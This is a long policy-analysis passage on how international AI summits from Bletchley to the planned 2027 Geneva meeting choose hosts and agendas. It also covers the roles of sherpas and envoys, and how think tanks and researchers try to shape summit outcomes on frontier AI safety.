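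The government replied that its guests were the right mix of governments, academics, companies and civil society. In the chair's summary, it counted about 150 representatives and cited the wider discussions that several British bodies had hosted beforehand. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody outside government and industry had been heard. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about topics, because the discussions took place in October, after Britain had published its objectives, so outsiders could comment on the agenda but not help choose it.

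Hosts also decide what rank of guest to invite. Velasco and colleagues noted that some countries had sent heads of government to the summits while others had sent lower-level officials, which could cause tension and suggest uneven commitment. Switzerland plans to avoid this problem in Geneva by inviting mainly the ministers responsible for AI, along with representatives of countries that have already hosted. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, said this would make the discussions concrete, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* gives another reason, that a leaders' meeting would cost too much.

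The host chooses whether to invite national leaders or ministers. Velasco and colleagues argued that having national leaders attend helps sherpas, the officials who negotiate on a leader's behalf, because governments want something to announce when their leader is on stage. Ministers may know the subject better, but their attendance puts less pressure on officials at home to agree to anything.

### Preparatory groups and the draft text

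Months of preparation determine which proposals are ready when the summit begins. Before the Paris summit, France set up working groups open to outsiders and hosted affiliated events. These gave trade unions, researchers and cultural bodies more ways to take part than they had at Bletchley, and also increased the number of topics competing for a place in the final statement.

Outsiders sometimes organise their own preparations for a summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports on a roundtable and a call for written input that had drawn 55 submissions by April 2026. Switzerland fixed its priorities four months later, so the contributors had a better chance than the British campaigners of influencing the choice of topics. It is hard to trace whether they did, because the organisers summarised the themes without naming anyone. The organisers also do not present their report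 as a representative survey.

The host's officials draft the declaration and negotiate it with other governments, mostly in private. Hosts do not normally publish successive drafts, so outsiders can rarely tell what the host wanted and failed to get. The host can also publish a text that no other government has to approve. Britain issued its chair's summary in its own name, described the list of themes as incomplete and included some points because they were priorities "for the UK itself, beyond its role as Chair". The summary could therefore include a proposal, absent from the declaration, to presume models dangerous until proven safe.

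A summit's summary does little to bind the next host. France did not have to give the bolder proposals from Bletchley a theme at the Paris summit, and it didn't. A deadline was more effective. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks before Paris, so that date drew attention to frontier safety regardless of what France chose to discuss. Velasco and colleagues thought the regular schedule of meetings had been essential in turning early discussions into firm commitments like this one.

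### Announcements on the side

Some of a summit's best-known results are never negotiated. At Bletchley, Britain announced its AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. It also announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. Britain's science ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio's scientific report, and the other countries welcomed the plan.

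France used the attention on the Paris summit to promote its own economic policy. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in AI in France, much of it for data centres. The other governments had no part in this policy.

Announcements like these let a host act on a topic even if the guests will not. Britain could not have made 27 other countries set up testing institutes, but it could open one and invite them to work with it. The weakness is that such announcements don't bind the host's successors, and each country decides for itself whether to copy the idea.

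### Choosing the next host

No rule determines how a country becomes host. Velasco and colleagues called the process ad hoc and complained that it made long-term planning difficult. When the Bletchley summit ended, South Korea and France were already lined up to host the next ones. Britain co-organised the Seoul summit, which gave it some influence over the agenda for one more summit, and safety remained one of that summit's three goals. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted in 2026.

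Switzerland's route to hosting is better documented. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced in June 2025, eight months before India's summit, that the government intended to host and had told two ministries to prepare with India's help. In January 2026 the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirmed that the funding was in place and that the final decision would be made at the New Delhi meeting. There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, told a session of heads of state and ministers that his country was ready. He also said he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the 2028 host, as Swissinfo reported.

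In practice, a government becomes the next host by volunteering, persuading the current host and paying for the summit. This favours countries that have money and want the publicity. It also means that nobody asks a candidate what it would do about frontier safety before it is chosen. If the agenda depends on the host, the choice of the next host may affect the series more than any paragraph in the declaration.

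### The plan for Geneva

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, gives the summit's motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), dated 12 August. The document names two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the preparations.

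The previous autumn, Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) had listed human rights and fundamental rights as one focus of the summit. The August announcement names neither as a priority, although both could come under trust. The English wording of the second priority refers to the safe use of AI, whereas Swiss reports in German say it also covers development. The difference matters for frontier safety because many proposed safeguards, such as testing a model during training, apply before anyone uses the model.

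Switzerland has been open about what it wants for itself. Rösti told an industry forum in September that the main aim was to show how attractive the country is to AI companies, and the other was to advance international cooperation. *Geneva as a stage*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds the diplomatic ambition of being a fair mediator between the major power blocs.

The government expects the main event to cost around 6 million Swiss francs and wants companies to pay part of the bill. Under its rule, sponsors' money "will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes", but the August announcement does not explain how officials will enforce this. The rule also covers only one route to influence. The industry association digitalswitzerland is an official partner and plans a large side event, according to its *Geneva AI Summit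 Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. A company also does not need to sponsor anything if the minister already shares its view of regulation. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reported that Rösti told an audience from business and research at the September forum that companies should set their own standards for trustworthy AI, beyond what the Council of Europe's convention requires.

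On 2 October, members of all the groups in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, pressed the government for a different agenda. Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA* reported that they wanted extreme risks at the centre of the summit and verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. Three days later, Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland was still refining the summit's themes.

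The government then opposed one demand and accepted another. A motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 co-signatories called for Switzerland to use Geneva to start a process towards a binding treaty on severe AI risks. The government shared some of the concern but opposed the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). About a week later it agreed to accept a set of motions from the cross-party group. These would oblige it to work in Geneva towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. They would also oblige it to support an international network for shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* noted that the government gave no reasons.

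One of the backers, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, has claimed some of the credit. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, a column published by Inside IT on 25 November, he wrote that the motions had got a lot moving and that the government, after some hesitation, had come to want a more ambitious summit. The dates fit his account, and the group had a way to reach ministers, who must answer parliamentary motions. But the UN call for control of frontier models and the Paris Declaration came in the same weeks, so the government had other reasons to act. The motions were also not yet binding when the government responded, because a motion needs the approval of both chambers and the National Council had not yet voted.

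Even if both chambers approve, they can only require Switzerland to seek minimum standards. Other governments would still have to agree to them, and those governments have heard Rösti say that regulation should be minimal. The hosts are aiming only for a joint declaration, which governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates a year later.

### Four ways to set the agenda

The Swiss dispute is about how one host should use its freedom. Velasco and colleagues asked whether hosts should have so much freedom, and compared four models.

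In the host-led model, which the summit series has used so far, one government chooses the topics after consulting whomever it likes. The host has a strong incentive to make the summit succeed because its reputation is at stake, and it can react quickly to events. But topics may change completely from one year to the next, and unfinished work may lapse.

A second possibility is to run parallel workstreams, as the G20 does and as France did. Separate groups develop their own agendas and send recommendations to the main meeting. Specialists can then keep working on a topic even when political leaders turn to another. This takes a lot of money and coordination, and the groups may miss connections between their subjects.

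Under coordinated succession, three consecutive hosts would write a shared plan. The idea comes from the EU, where the three governments next in line for the Council presidency agree an 18-month programme. Each host would still choose priorities for its own summit within the plan.

The remaining model puts an international steering committee in charge of strategic direction. The Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada launched in 2018, has used one. A committee can keep long-term goals in view, but its members may struggle to agree. Velasco and colleagues warned that outside experts can end up as token participants.

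They preferred coordinated succession because it offers some continuity and still gives the host a reason to care. They thought the summits had worked because presidents and prime ministers invested in them personally, and that a leader who merely carries out a committee's programme has less to gain. They proposed two tracks, with a committee of leading AI countries setting the agenda on advanced AI and the host setting it on public benefits.

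The memo lists several objections to its own preferred model. Three hosts must agree, the largest may dominate, and a plan written in advance may no longer be suitable when the technology changes. The proposed division of authority is also unclear. The committee would set the agenda on advanced AI, yet hosts would keep the final say over their summits' outcomes. If the committee wanted testing standards and the host did not, each could claim the authority to decide.

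A more serious problem is that continuity preserves whatever the three hosts agree on. A trio of Britain, South Korea and France might have kept frontier safety prominent in Paris, but one of France, India and Switzerland could just as easily have agreed on a broad agenda and made it harder for Switzerland to return to safety in 2027. EU governments in a trio also deal with one another every week and will hold the presidency again. AI summit hosts can't count on either, so they have less reason to honour a predecessor's plan.

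Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the memo recommends giving leading AI companies a place in the talks on advanced AI, if only as observers. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had advised Sunak on AI, and organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop that informed the text. Their experience makes the practical advice more credible, but their involvement is a reason for some caution about the memo's judgement that the first two summits had been a success. Researchers from Chinese institutions and from safety organisations also contributed as authors, and the memo states that not every author endorsed every recommendation.

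The memo was finished before the Paris summit, so it does not cover the American and British refusals to sign the summit's declaration. Since then, governments have informally adopted parts of its proposal. Switzerland prepared its bid with India, Parmelin has promised continuity between the two summits, and the host for 2028 was known two years ahead, as the memo recommended. Geneva's declaration is also meant to carry over to the next summit. Governments may not have taken these ideas from the memo, since the G20 already has past, present and future hosts work together.

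The more demanding proposals have made less progress. Switzerland's August announcement describes an organisation inside the federal administration under Gianotti. It mentions no core group of AI powers, no committee with authority over the agenda and no staff who would move on to the next host.

### Whether the wider agenda is a loss

Critics of the wider agenda can point to unfinished work, since the themes of Paris and New Delhi leave out the bolder proposals from Bletchley. Velasco and colleagues argued for a narrow focus because no existing forum specialised in the most capable systems, although the G7, the OECD and the UN all discussed AI. They feared that a broader summit would attract many more technology companies and be drawn into disputes such as how to regulate social media.

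Defenders of India's summit agenda see it as a correction to Bletchley's, which one government wrote and some of its guests thought too narrow. The UK government's summary of Bletchley records a call to tackle present harms with the same energy as frontier risks, and a concern that developing countries would feel the effects of AI without having the means to build it. India gave those countries a summit largely about access, and Parmelin praised it for bringing underrepresented voices into the discussion.

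The 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration do not settle the matter, because a text that requires little of its signatories is easy to endorse. The Bletchley Declaration also required little of governments. Seoul is a more useful case, because its organisers added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda and still obtained the most verifiable safety promises of the series. Widening the agenda did not in itself push safety off it. But Seoul, unlike Paris, had Britain as a co-organiser and a guest list close to Bletchley's.

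In November 2026, after a summer of serious incidents, President Macron called the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration. He had broadened the summit series in 2025, but within two years he returned to a narrow agenda, and he did so outside the series. Hosts' preferences evidently change with circumstances, and a government that wants to discuss frontier safety does not have to wait for its turn to host a summit. However, it gives up the summit's audience if it doesn't wait. About a hundred countries attended the 2025 summit in Paris, including many that will be affected by the technology but have no say in how companies build it.

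## How much can one official do?

A handful of people make a host government's choices. The leader decides to hold a summit and takes the credit or the blame for it. A sherpa or special envoy does most of the negotiating in the months before. Sherpas begin by asking other governments privately what they want and what they would refuse. They then circulate a draft declaration, collect objections and look for wording that more governments can accept. When they can't settle a disagreement, they pass it up to ministers or leave the subject out.

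Rishi Sunak appointed two representatives for the Bletchley summit, the technology investor Matt Clifford and the civil servant Jonathan Black. Six days after the summit, Clifford told British MPs that his team had been in touch with the White House and the US commerce department weekly, then daily (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). In a later interview, he recalled starting with a narrow idea of what Britain wanted on AI and what it could trade for it, but soon finding that every country and company had other business with Britain (ChinaTalk, *Matt Clifford*). Some big technology companies, for instance, disliked the Online Safety Bill, which was then going through Parliament.

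Leaders sometimes help negotiate the wording themselves. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported less than two weeks before the summit that Sunak wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The Bletchley Declaration kept his adjective but used it more cautiously, referring to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

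MPs asked Clifford which points had caused the most difficulty. He would not describe the negotiations, but he named three unanswered questions. One was whether developers should release powerful models openly, since nobody can take a model back once others have copied it. Another was whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues. The third came from countries that do not build frontier models, which asked where they fitted in when so few companies could afford to train one. The declaration mentions bias but takes no position on open models. Clifford did not say whether anyone proposed a clause on them and lost, so the omission may be a nondecision or just an unfinished argument.

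### The making of the Bletchley agenda

Official documents and press reports from 2023 give this sequence:

- 24 May: Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss safety and governance, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023).
- 7 June: Sunak announces an autumn summit on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* stresses the role of "likeminded allies". ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reports that he also hopes for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN.
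- June: the technology investor Ian Hogarth takes charge of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which already has £100 million to study the risks of advanced models.
- 17 August: UKTN's *Bletchley Park to host UK's AI safety summit in November* (2023) still describes a meeting of "like-minded" nations. By now, Clifford and Black are in post.
- 24 August: the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* confirms the venue and dates, and puts the two representatives in charge of negotiations.
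- 4 September: the UK government publishes the five objectives. Clifford and Black begin formal discussions with other countries in the same week.
- 1–2 November: the summit takes place.

Britain consulted some people before publishing the objectives, including civil society groups at a roundtable the previous week. But other governments entered formal talks after the objectives were public. By then it was late to argue about the summit's purpose, though they could still argue over the wording of the declaration.

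The participants' own accounts start earlier and explain more about motives. An Observer profile of Clifford, reproduced by Magzter, credits him with arranging a 2022 meeting between OpenAI's Sam Altman and Sunak, who soon became prime minister. It adds that the technology impressed Sunak but that he did not immediately understand its implications. Clifford may therefore have introduced Sunak to the subject early, but the profile is poor evidence that he changed Sunak's mind.

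TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), excerpted by Magzter, cites two people with knowledge of Sunak's May 2023 meeting with the three company heads. They said Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI, asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and invited them to the summit. But the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the official date of the meeting. The executives may have signed it before publication, or the two sources may have merged separate conversations. If the sources are right about the invitation, Sunak had settled on a summit about two weeks before he announced it.

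Clifford told MPs that Sunak chose safety because of the state of the technology that summer. He said that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and he expected companies to invest 10 to 100 times as much in the models due in 2024. Nobody could say in advance what those models would be able to do. In Clifford's account, Sunak saw limited time to act and thought Britain was small enough to move faster than other AI powers. Clifford had worked for Sunak and had reason to praise his judgement, but the June announcement also mentions the speed of development and the need for agile leadership.

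### Inviting China

Clifford told ChinaTalk that Britain decided early on to invite China because an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible without it. In June, however, the government was still publicly stressing like-minded allies. The two accounts are compatible if Britain had always planned a smaller meeting inside a larger one, and Clifford told MPs that it had. He also said that officials added a separate track for ministers to the second day after realising how much they had to discuss, so the format evidently changed during the preparations even if the decision to invite China did not.

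When Clifford and other members of the team went to Beijing, they met less resistance than they had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI presented much the same list of dangers as Western safety researchers, including models that copy themselves or help make biological weapons. Clifford thought the timing mattered too, because China felt behind in AI and American controls on exporting advanced chips seemed to be working. He was not sure that even the declaration's modest text would have been possible six months later.

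An envoy could find out whether Beijing was likely to accept, but the prime minister had to take the political risk of asking. Heale, in *Sunak’s Bletchley Park gamble pays off*, recalled protests from critics of China, and Clifford acknowledged that some members of Sunak's party disliked the idea. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, called the invitation "a very big call" by Sunak. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he presumed that Sunak had obtained American consent for it. If he was right, Britain did not decide the guest list alone.

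Clifford gave practical reasons for leaving China out of the testing agreement. He said that Chinese and Western developers did not serve each other's customers, and that intrusive testing depended on countries already cooperating on security. He denied that China had refused to sign anything, saying nobody had offered it that agreement.

People close to the talks could still get such details wrong. A week after the summit, Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed the commitment on testing. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation that had advised British officials before the summit and took part in its closed final session. According to Clifford, only nine companies, the G7, Singapore, South Korea and Australia had agreed to the commitment.

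### Sunak, his representatives and the taskforce

Sunak was not the first to raise the risks of frontier AI. G7 leaders had discussed AI at Hiroshima in May 2023, and the experts' warning of 30 May came before his announcement. He does better on the other three tests of influence. A word he lobbied for appeared in the declaration, and as host he had all the access he needed. The G7's code and President Biden's executive order on AI would probably have appeared without him, but neither could have led the United States and China to sign the same text. Martin argued that without Bletchley there would have been no summit, because other countries were not bidding to hold one.

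Sunak needed the office of prime minister to call the meeting. He was out of government for part of 2022, and holding the same views then would not have allowed him to convene anyone. The office also had limits, because Britain could call a meeting on its own but could not give itself authority over other countries' companies. At the time, Sunak also hoped for a global regulator and a CERN-style centre, but neither reached the five objectives.

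Clifford and Black have a stronger claim to having organised the summit quickly than to having chosen its topic, which Sunak announced about two months before they took up their posts. Clifford was already advising Sunak on the taskforce by June, so he may have influenced the choice informally. He worked on the summit for only ten weeks, followed by a two-week handover. He knew the AI industry, and Black had diplomatic experience. The Ditchley Foundation's *Jonathan Black* lists him as a former G7 and G20 sherpa and deputy national security adviser. Other capable officials might also have obtained a declaration, though perhaps not by November.

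Hogarth influenced how the summit discussed AI safety. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times warning against a race to build "God-like AI". At Bletchley, his taskforce opened the roundtables on risk with demonstrations of what models could already do. In one, a model gave less ambitious advice to a person who seemed to be working class. Emran Mian, a senior official, told MPs that this material had "animated" the discussions, although much of it had not been peer reviewed. The taskforce's advisory board also introduced officials to Yoshua Bengio, who went on to lead the scientific report. Hogarth had money and staff for this work because the government had created the taskforce before he arrived.

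### Anne Bouverot's proposals before and after Paris

Anne Bouverot, Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the 2025 summit, came to the job with a published list of proposals. In September 2023 the French government had asked her and the economist Philippe Aghion to chair a national commission on AI. Their March 2024 report predicted neither mass unemployment from AI nor an automatic rise in growth. Most of its 25 recommendations were for France and covered areas such as training, computing power and investment. It also proposed a world AI organisation, an international fund for AI in the public interest, and a solidarity scheme for developing countries.

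The fund came closest to being carried out. At the Paris summit, France launched a foundation called Current AI with charities and companies, which together pledged an initial $400 million for public-interest projects. The fund needed only willing donors, unlike a world organisation or the solidarity scheme, neither of which the summit created.

This is reasonable evidence that the commission's work reached the summit, since the proposal came first and Bouverot had direct access to the preparations. It is weaker evidence of her personal influence, because Aghion and the other members helped write the report, and Martin Tisné, who led the summit's work on public-interest AI, was closely involved in creating the foundation. Macron had also been promoting French AI since at least 2018. He knew Bouverot's views when he chose her, so she may have succeeded because they already agreed.

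France had four prime ministers between the start of the commission and the summit, and the public-interest fund outlasted three of them. Macron was president throughout, so this is little evidence of whether the fund could have survived his departure.

### Preparing New Delhi and Geneva

India put its information technology ministry in charge of preparing its summit. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, provided political leadership. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, and Abhishek Singh, who ran the government's IndiaAI Mission, did much of the organising.

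The cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, almost two years before the summit. It covered computing capacity, datasets, applications, skills, finance for start-ups, and safe and trusted AI. Several of these subjects reappeared among the summit's themes. The officials could therefore extend a domestic programme that already had a budget and a staff instead of inventing an international agenda.

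This makes it hard to separate Singh's influence from that of his office. He had access to the preparations, and the themes resemble the programme he ran, but his successor would probably have offered something similar. Narendra Modi was prime minister before and after the mission began, so there was no change of government to test this against. In New Delhi, the institution seems to have mattered more than the individual.

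Fabiola Gianotti had even less opportunity to choose the main topics for Geneva. The Swiss government announced its two priorities and her appointment on the same day. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that she will help to define the summit's themes, bring in senior participants and encourage initiatives that could follow from it. She oversees the preparations, while the environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the work inside government.

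Gianotti's two terms as head of CERN gave her long experience running a scientific organisation for many governments, and her contacts may bring people to Geneva who would ignore an ordinary invitation. Neither gives her the authority to commit Switzerland to a treaty, which the government has already declined to pursue. If Geneva produces the minimum safety standards that Swiss parliamentarians requested, the parliamentarians will deserve more credit than Gianotti for raising the issue, but she could still deserve credit for getting other governments to accept the standards.

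### What outlasted Sunak

The clearest change of sponsor happened in Britain. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and his successor, Keir Starmer, put more weight on growth. New Statesman (2026) reports that a couple of months after Labour took office, Starmer told his cabinet to be optimistic about AI's potential. His technology secretary, Peter Kyle, later called AI a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector.

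Clifford advised both Sunak and Starmer. Under Sunak he negotiated a declaration about catastrophic risk, and under Starmer he wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. The plan recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, but it was mainly about how Britain could build and use more AI. Clifford had kept much of his expertise and access, but the new government gave him a different assignment.

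The institute survived. Mian had told MPs in 2023 that Sunak's government intended to spend £100 million on the work over two years and maintain that level of funding until the end of the decade. The institute had also recruited specialists and begun negotiating access to companies' models, so closing it would have meant giving up a capability few other governments had. Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias, which Clifford had told MPs was a safety issue.

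The promise that the next two meetings would be AI safety summits had the least institutional support, and it faded sooner. Clifford told the committee that South Korea and France had accepted this, but added that the hosts would decide what to discuss. South Korea dropped "safety" from the title while Sunak was still prime minister. Clifford had left his post the week after Bletchley, when his department had not yet decided who would lead its work on later summits.

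### Do officials only carry out national interests?

A sceptic could say that all these people were replaceable because their governments had interests of their own. Martin thought it self-evident that leading on AI safety served Britain. India wanted access to computing power and France wanted investment, whoever wrote their invitations. In 1999 the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik found that European Community officials' personal initiatives in major treaty negotiations had usually been late or redundant, because governments could supply the ideas and do the bargaining themselves. His argument may apply even more strongly to sherpas, because they work for governments.

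The sceptic's argument is strong for New Delhi, and largely for Paris, but it explains Britain less well. Britain's priorities changed with the new government in July 2024, although its geography, its universities and Google DeepMind's London headquarters did not. If the priorities changed because the new government understood the national interest differently, then the national interest depends on the current leader's view of it, and it matters a great deal who the leader is and who briefs them.

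The theory also assumes that governments know what they want. In 2023, Clifford was surprised by how few countries outside the United States and China had thought about what AI would do to their economies and societies. An official who arrives with a draft has unusual influence over a government that has no position of its own. The Bletchley team met many such governments, but Gianotti will meet fewer. By November 2026, dozens of governments had endorsed summit declarations, and several had testing institutes and AI industries to protect, so their sherpas will come to Geneva with instructions.

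## How do researchers get an issue taken up?

Researchers cannot call a summit or sign a declaration, but officials facing an unfamiliar technology need somebody to explain it to them. The political scientist Peter Haas studied groups of experts who do this, which he called epistemic communities. Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project that they expect to improve human welfare.

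Haas argued that a government that does not understand how a problem works cannot easily tell what its own interests are. In his account, experts describe the problem's causes and likely consequences, and officials use this to work out what they want. If some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of how those institutions routinely work. The case studies included whaling, nuclear arms control, the ozone layer and economic planning after the Second World War. In the last of these, experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. Haas accepted that international power strongly limits how far states follow expert advice.

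AI safety researchers only partly fit the definition of an epistemic community. Many share a project, but the field has no settled standard for judging evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, yet Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while LeCun has dismissed the idea as nonsense. The group also extends well beyond scientists. Jade Leung, for example, led work on AI governance at OpenAI before she joined the British government's taskforce in 2023. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the concept had looked only at scientists, which would miss much of what happens in AI policy.

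### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

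Several governments and parliaments acted in the same weeks:

- 17 April: twelve members of the European Parliament respond to the pause letter by asking President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen to convene a world summit on AI.
- 24 April: the British government announces its Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 16 May: a US Senate subcommittee questions OpenAI's Sam Altman. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had signed the pause letter.
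- 20 May: G7 leaders in Hiroshima agree to start talks on generative AI.
- 24 May: Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies.
- 7 June: Sunak announces the summit that took place at Bletchley.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) credits the pause letter with sparking Senate hearings, a formal reply from the European Parliament and a call from UNESCO for a global ethical framework. These claims vary in accuracy. The parliamentary reply did answer the letter, but it came from twelve members, not the whole Parliament. UNESCO also cited the letter, but its member states had adopted the framework in November 2021, so it was using the letter to promote existing work. The Senate would probably have held hearings anyway, since ChatGPT had become widely used over the winter.

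The twelve members' request is the best evidence that the pause letter mattered, because it publicly proposed a summit seven weeks before Sunak announced one. But no company stopped training, and no summit put a moratorium on its agenda. In September, the institute acknowledged that the race had only accelerated.

The British government's note on the 24 May meeting mentioned "existential threats" before the extinction statement came out, so the statement did not introduce the government to the subject. It did give politicians a quotable sentence signed by famous people. Within a day or so, Sunak assured the public that the government was looking at the matter carefully. Von der Leyen read the sentence out in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September, and Sunak quoted it on 26 October. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction. A leader can quote researchers in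 a speech without asking anyone, but a negotiated text has to be acceptable to governments that never endorsed their words.

### What think tanks proposed before Bletchley

Policy organisations had more specific requests. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* (Garfinkel and Heim, July 2023) reported on a workshop held by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford. The British government had not yet published detailed aims for the summit, and the participants suggested six kinds of outcome: statements agreed by states, the beginnings of new international institutions, wider use of British policies, commitments from AI companies, better understanding of the risks, and further summits.

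Several participants also argued for inviting China. They said that the OECD and the G7 would leave it out by default, that Chinese policy might soon become harder to influence, and that China would be more likely to accept principles it had helped write. One participant disagreed, saying China's presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim thought smaller side meetings might reduce that problem, and Britain did something similar on the second day at Bletchley. This doesn't show that they influenced Britain, because according to Matt Clifford, it had planned the summit that way from early on.

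The Future of Life Institute published its proposals on 10 September, six days after the government announced the summit's five objectives. The proposals came too late to affect the objectives but could still affect the programme and the declaration. The institute's draft declaration would have committed states to meet every six months, require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, monitor large concentrations of computing power and restrict the open release of models above a capability threshold. The institute also wanted licences for large training runs and a working group to design a new global agency.

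It proposed three sessions: existing harms, catastrophic accidents involving loss of control, and misuse. *The UK AI Safety Summit tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out the official programme just before the meeting. That programme included sessions on loss of control and on risks from integrating AI into society, such as bias and election disruption. The two overlap considerably, but by then these were standard ways of dividing up the subject.

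The Carnegie Endowment makes the most direct claim of influence. Cuéllar, its president at the time, wrote that Carnegie staff had helped sketch the possibility of an AI institute, made an early case for an international panel of experts, and argued for an international commitment to test models before release.

Carnegie had a seat in the final closed session, so it had access, but it is harder to show that its ideas came first. Canada and France had already proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, modelled on the IPCC, the climate panel. The taskforce that became Britain's AI Safety Institute had been recruiting researchers to test models since June 2023. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October and promised that it would share its findings worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). Carnegie may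 well have helped officials decide how to turn a temporary taskforce into a permanent body. Showing that it did more would require a dated memo or an official's confirmation.

| Proposal | Who made it | What happened at Bletchley or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| A joint statement on extreme risks | Garfinkel and Heim; Future of Life Institute | The declaration recognises potential catastrophic harm |
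| More summits | Garfinkel and Heim (yearly); Future of Life Institute (every six months) | Seoul followed after six months, Paris nine months later |
| Companies submit safety plans beforehand | Future of Life Institute | Seven developers published safety policies on 27 October |
| Testing before release | Cuéllar; Future of Life Institute (compulsory and independent) | A smaller group agreed on voluntary testing |
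| An international expert panel | Cuéllar | A scientific report under Bengio, without a permanent organisation |
| A new global agency | Future of Life Institute; Garfinkel and Heim, as a possibility | Not adopted |
| Limits on openly released models | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |
| Licences for large training runs | Future of Life Institute | Not adopted |

Britain could carry out several of the successful proposals itself, or with a few willing partners. The others required new laws or an authority over other countries' companies. Demanding proposals that succeeded usually lost their compulsory part before they were adopted, as testing before release did.

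Other organisations were talking to the same officials. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, described conversations inside and outside government over the previous couple of months and said it hoped the summit would move the discussion towards enforcement. The circle was small, and the Future of Life Institute's list of recommended experts for the summit included staff from both GovAI and CLTR. When several organisations that read and recommend one another make the same proposal, an official may take this as independent agreement, and an outsider cannot easily tell whose idea it was.

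### The same proposers under another host

Good proposals and good contacts are not enough. GovAI had better ones before the Paris summit than before Bletchley, but it did no better there. In November 2024 it co-hosted a conference with Britain's AI Safety Institute, an official event ahead of the French summit, where companies reported on their safety frameworks. In January 2025 *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, called for a clear focus on the safety of advanced AI, a more open way of choosing hosts, senior participation from the United States and China, and more Chinese signatories to the companies' Seoul commitments.

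Senior American and Chinese representatives came to Paris, but France had settled the summit's themes long before. The summit produced no American signature and no new commitment on frontier models. Dennis and colleagues had advised that securing earlier commitments might matter more than adding new ones, because the incoming American administration's position was uncertain. Their links with the British institute gave them no control over France's agenda.

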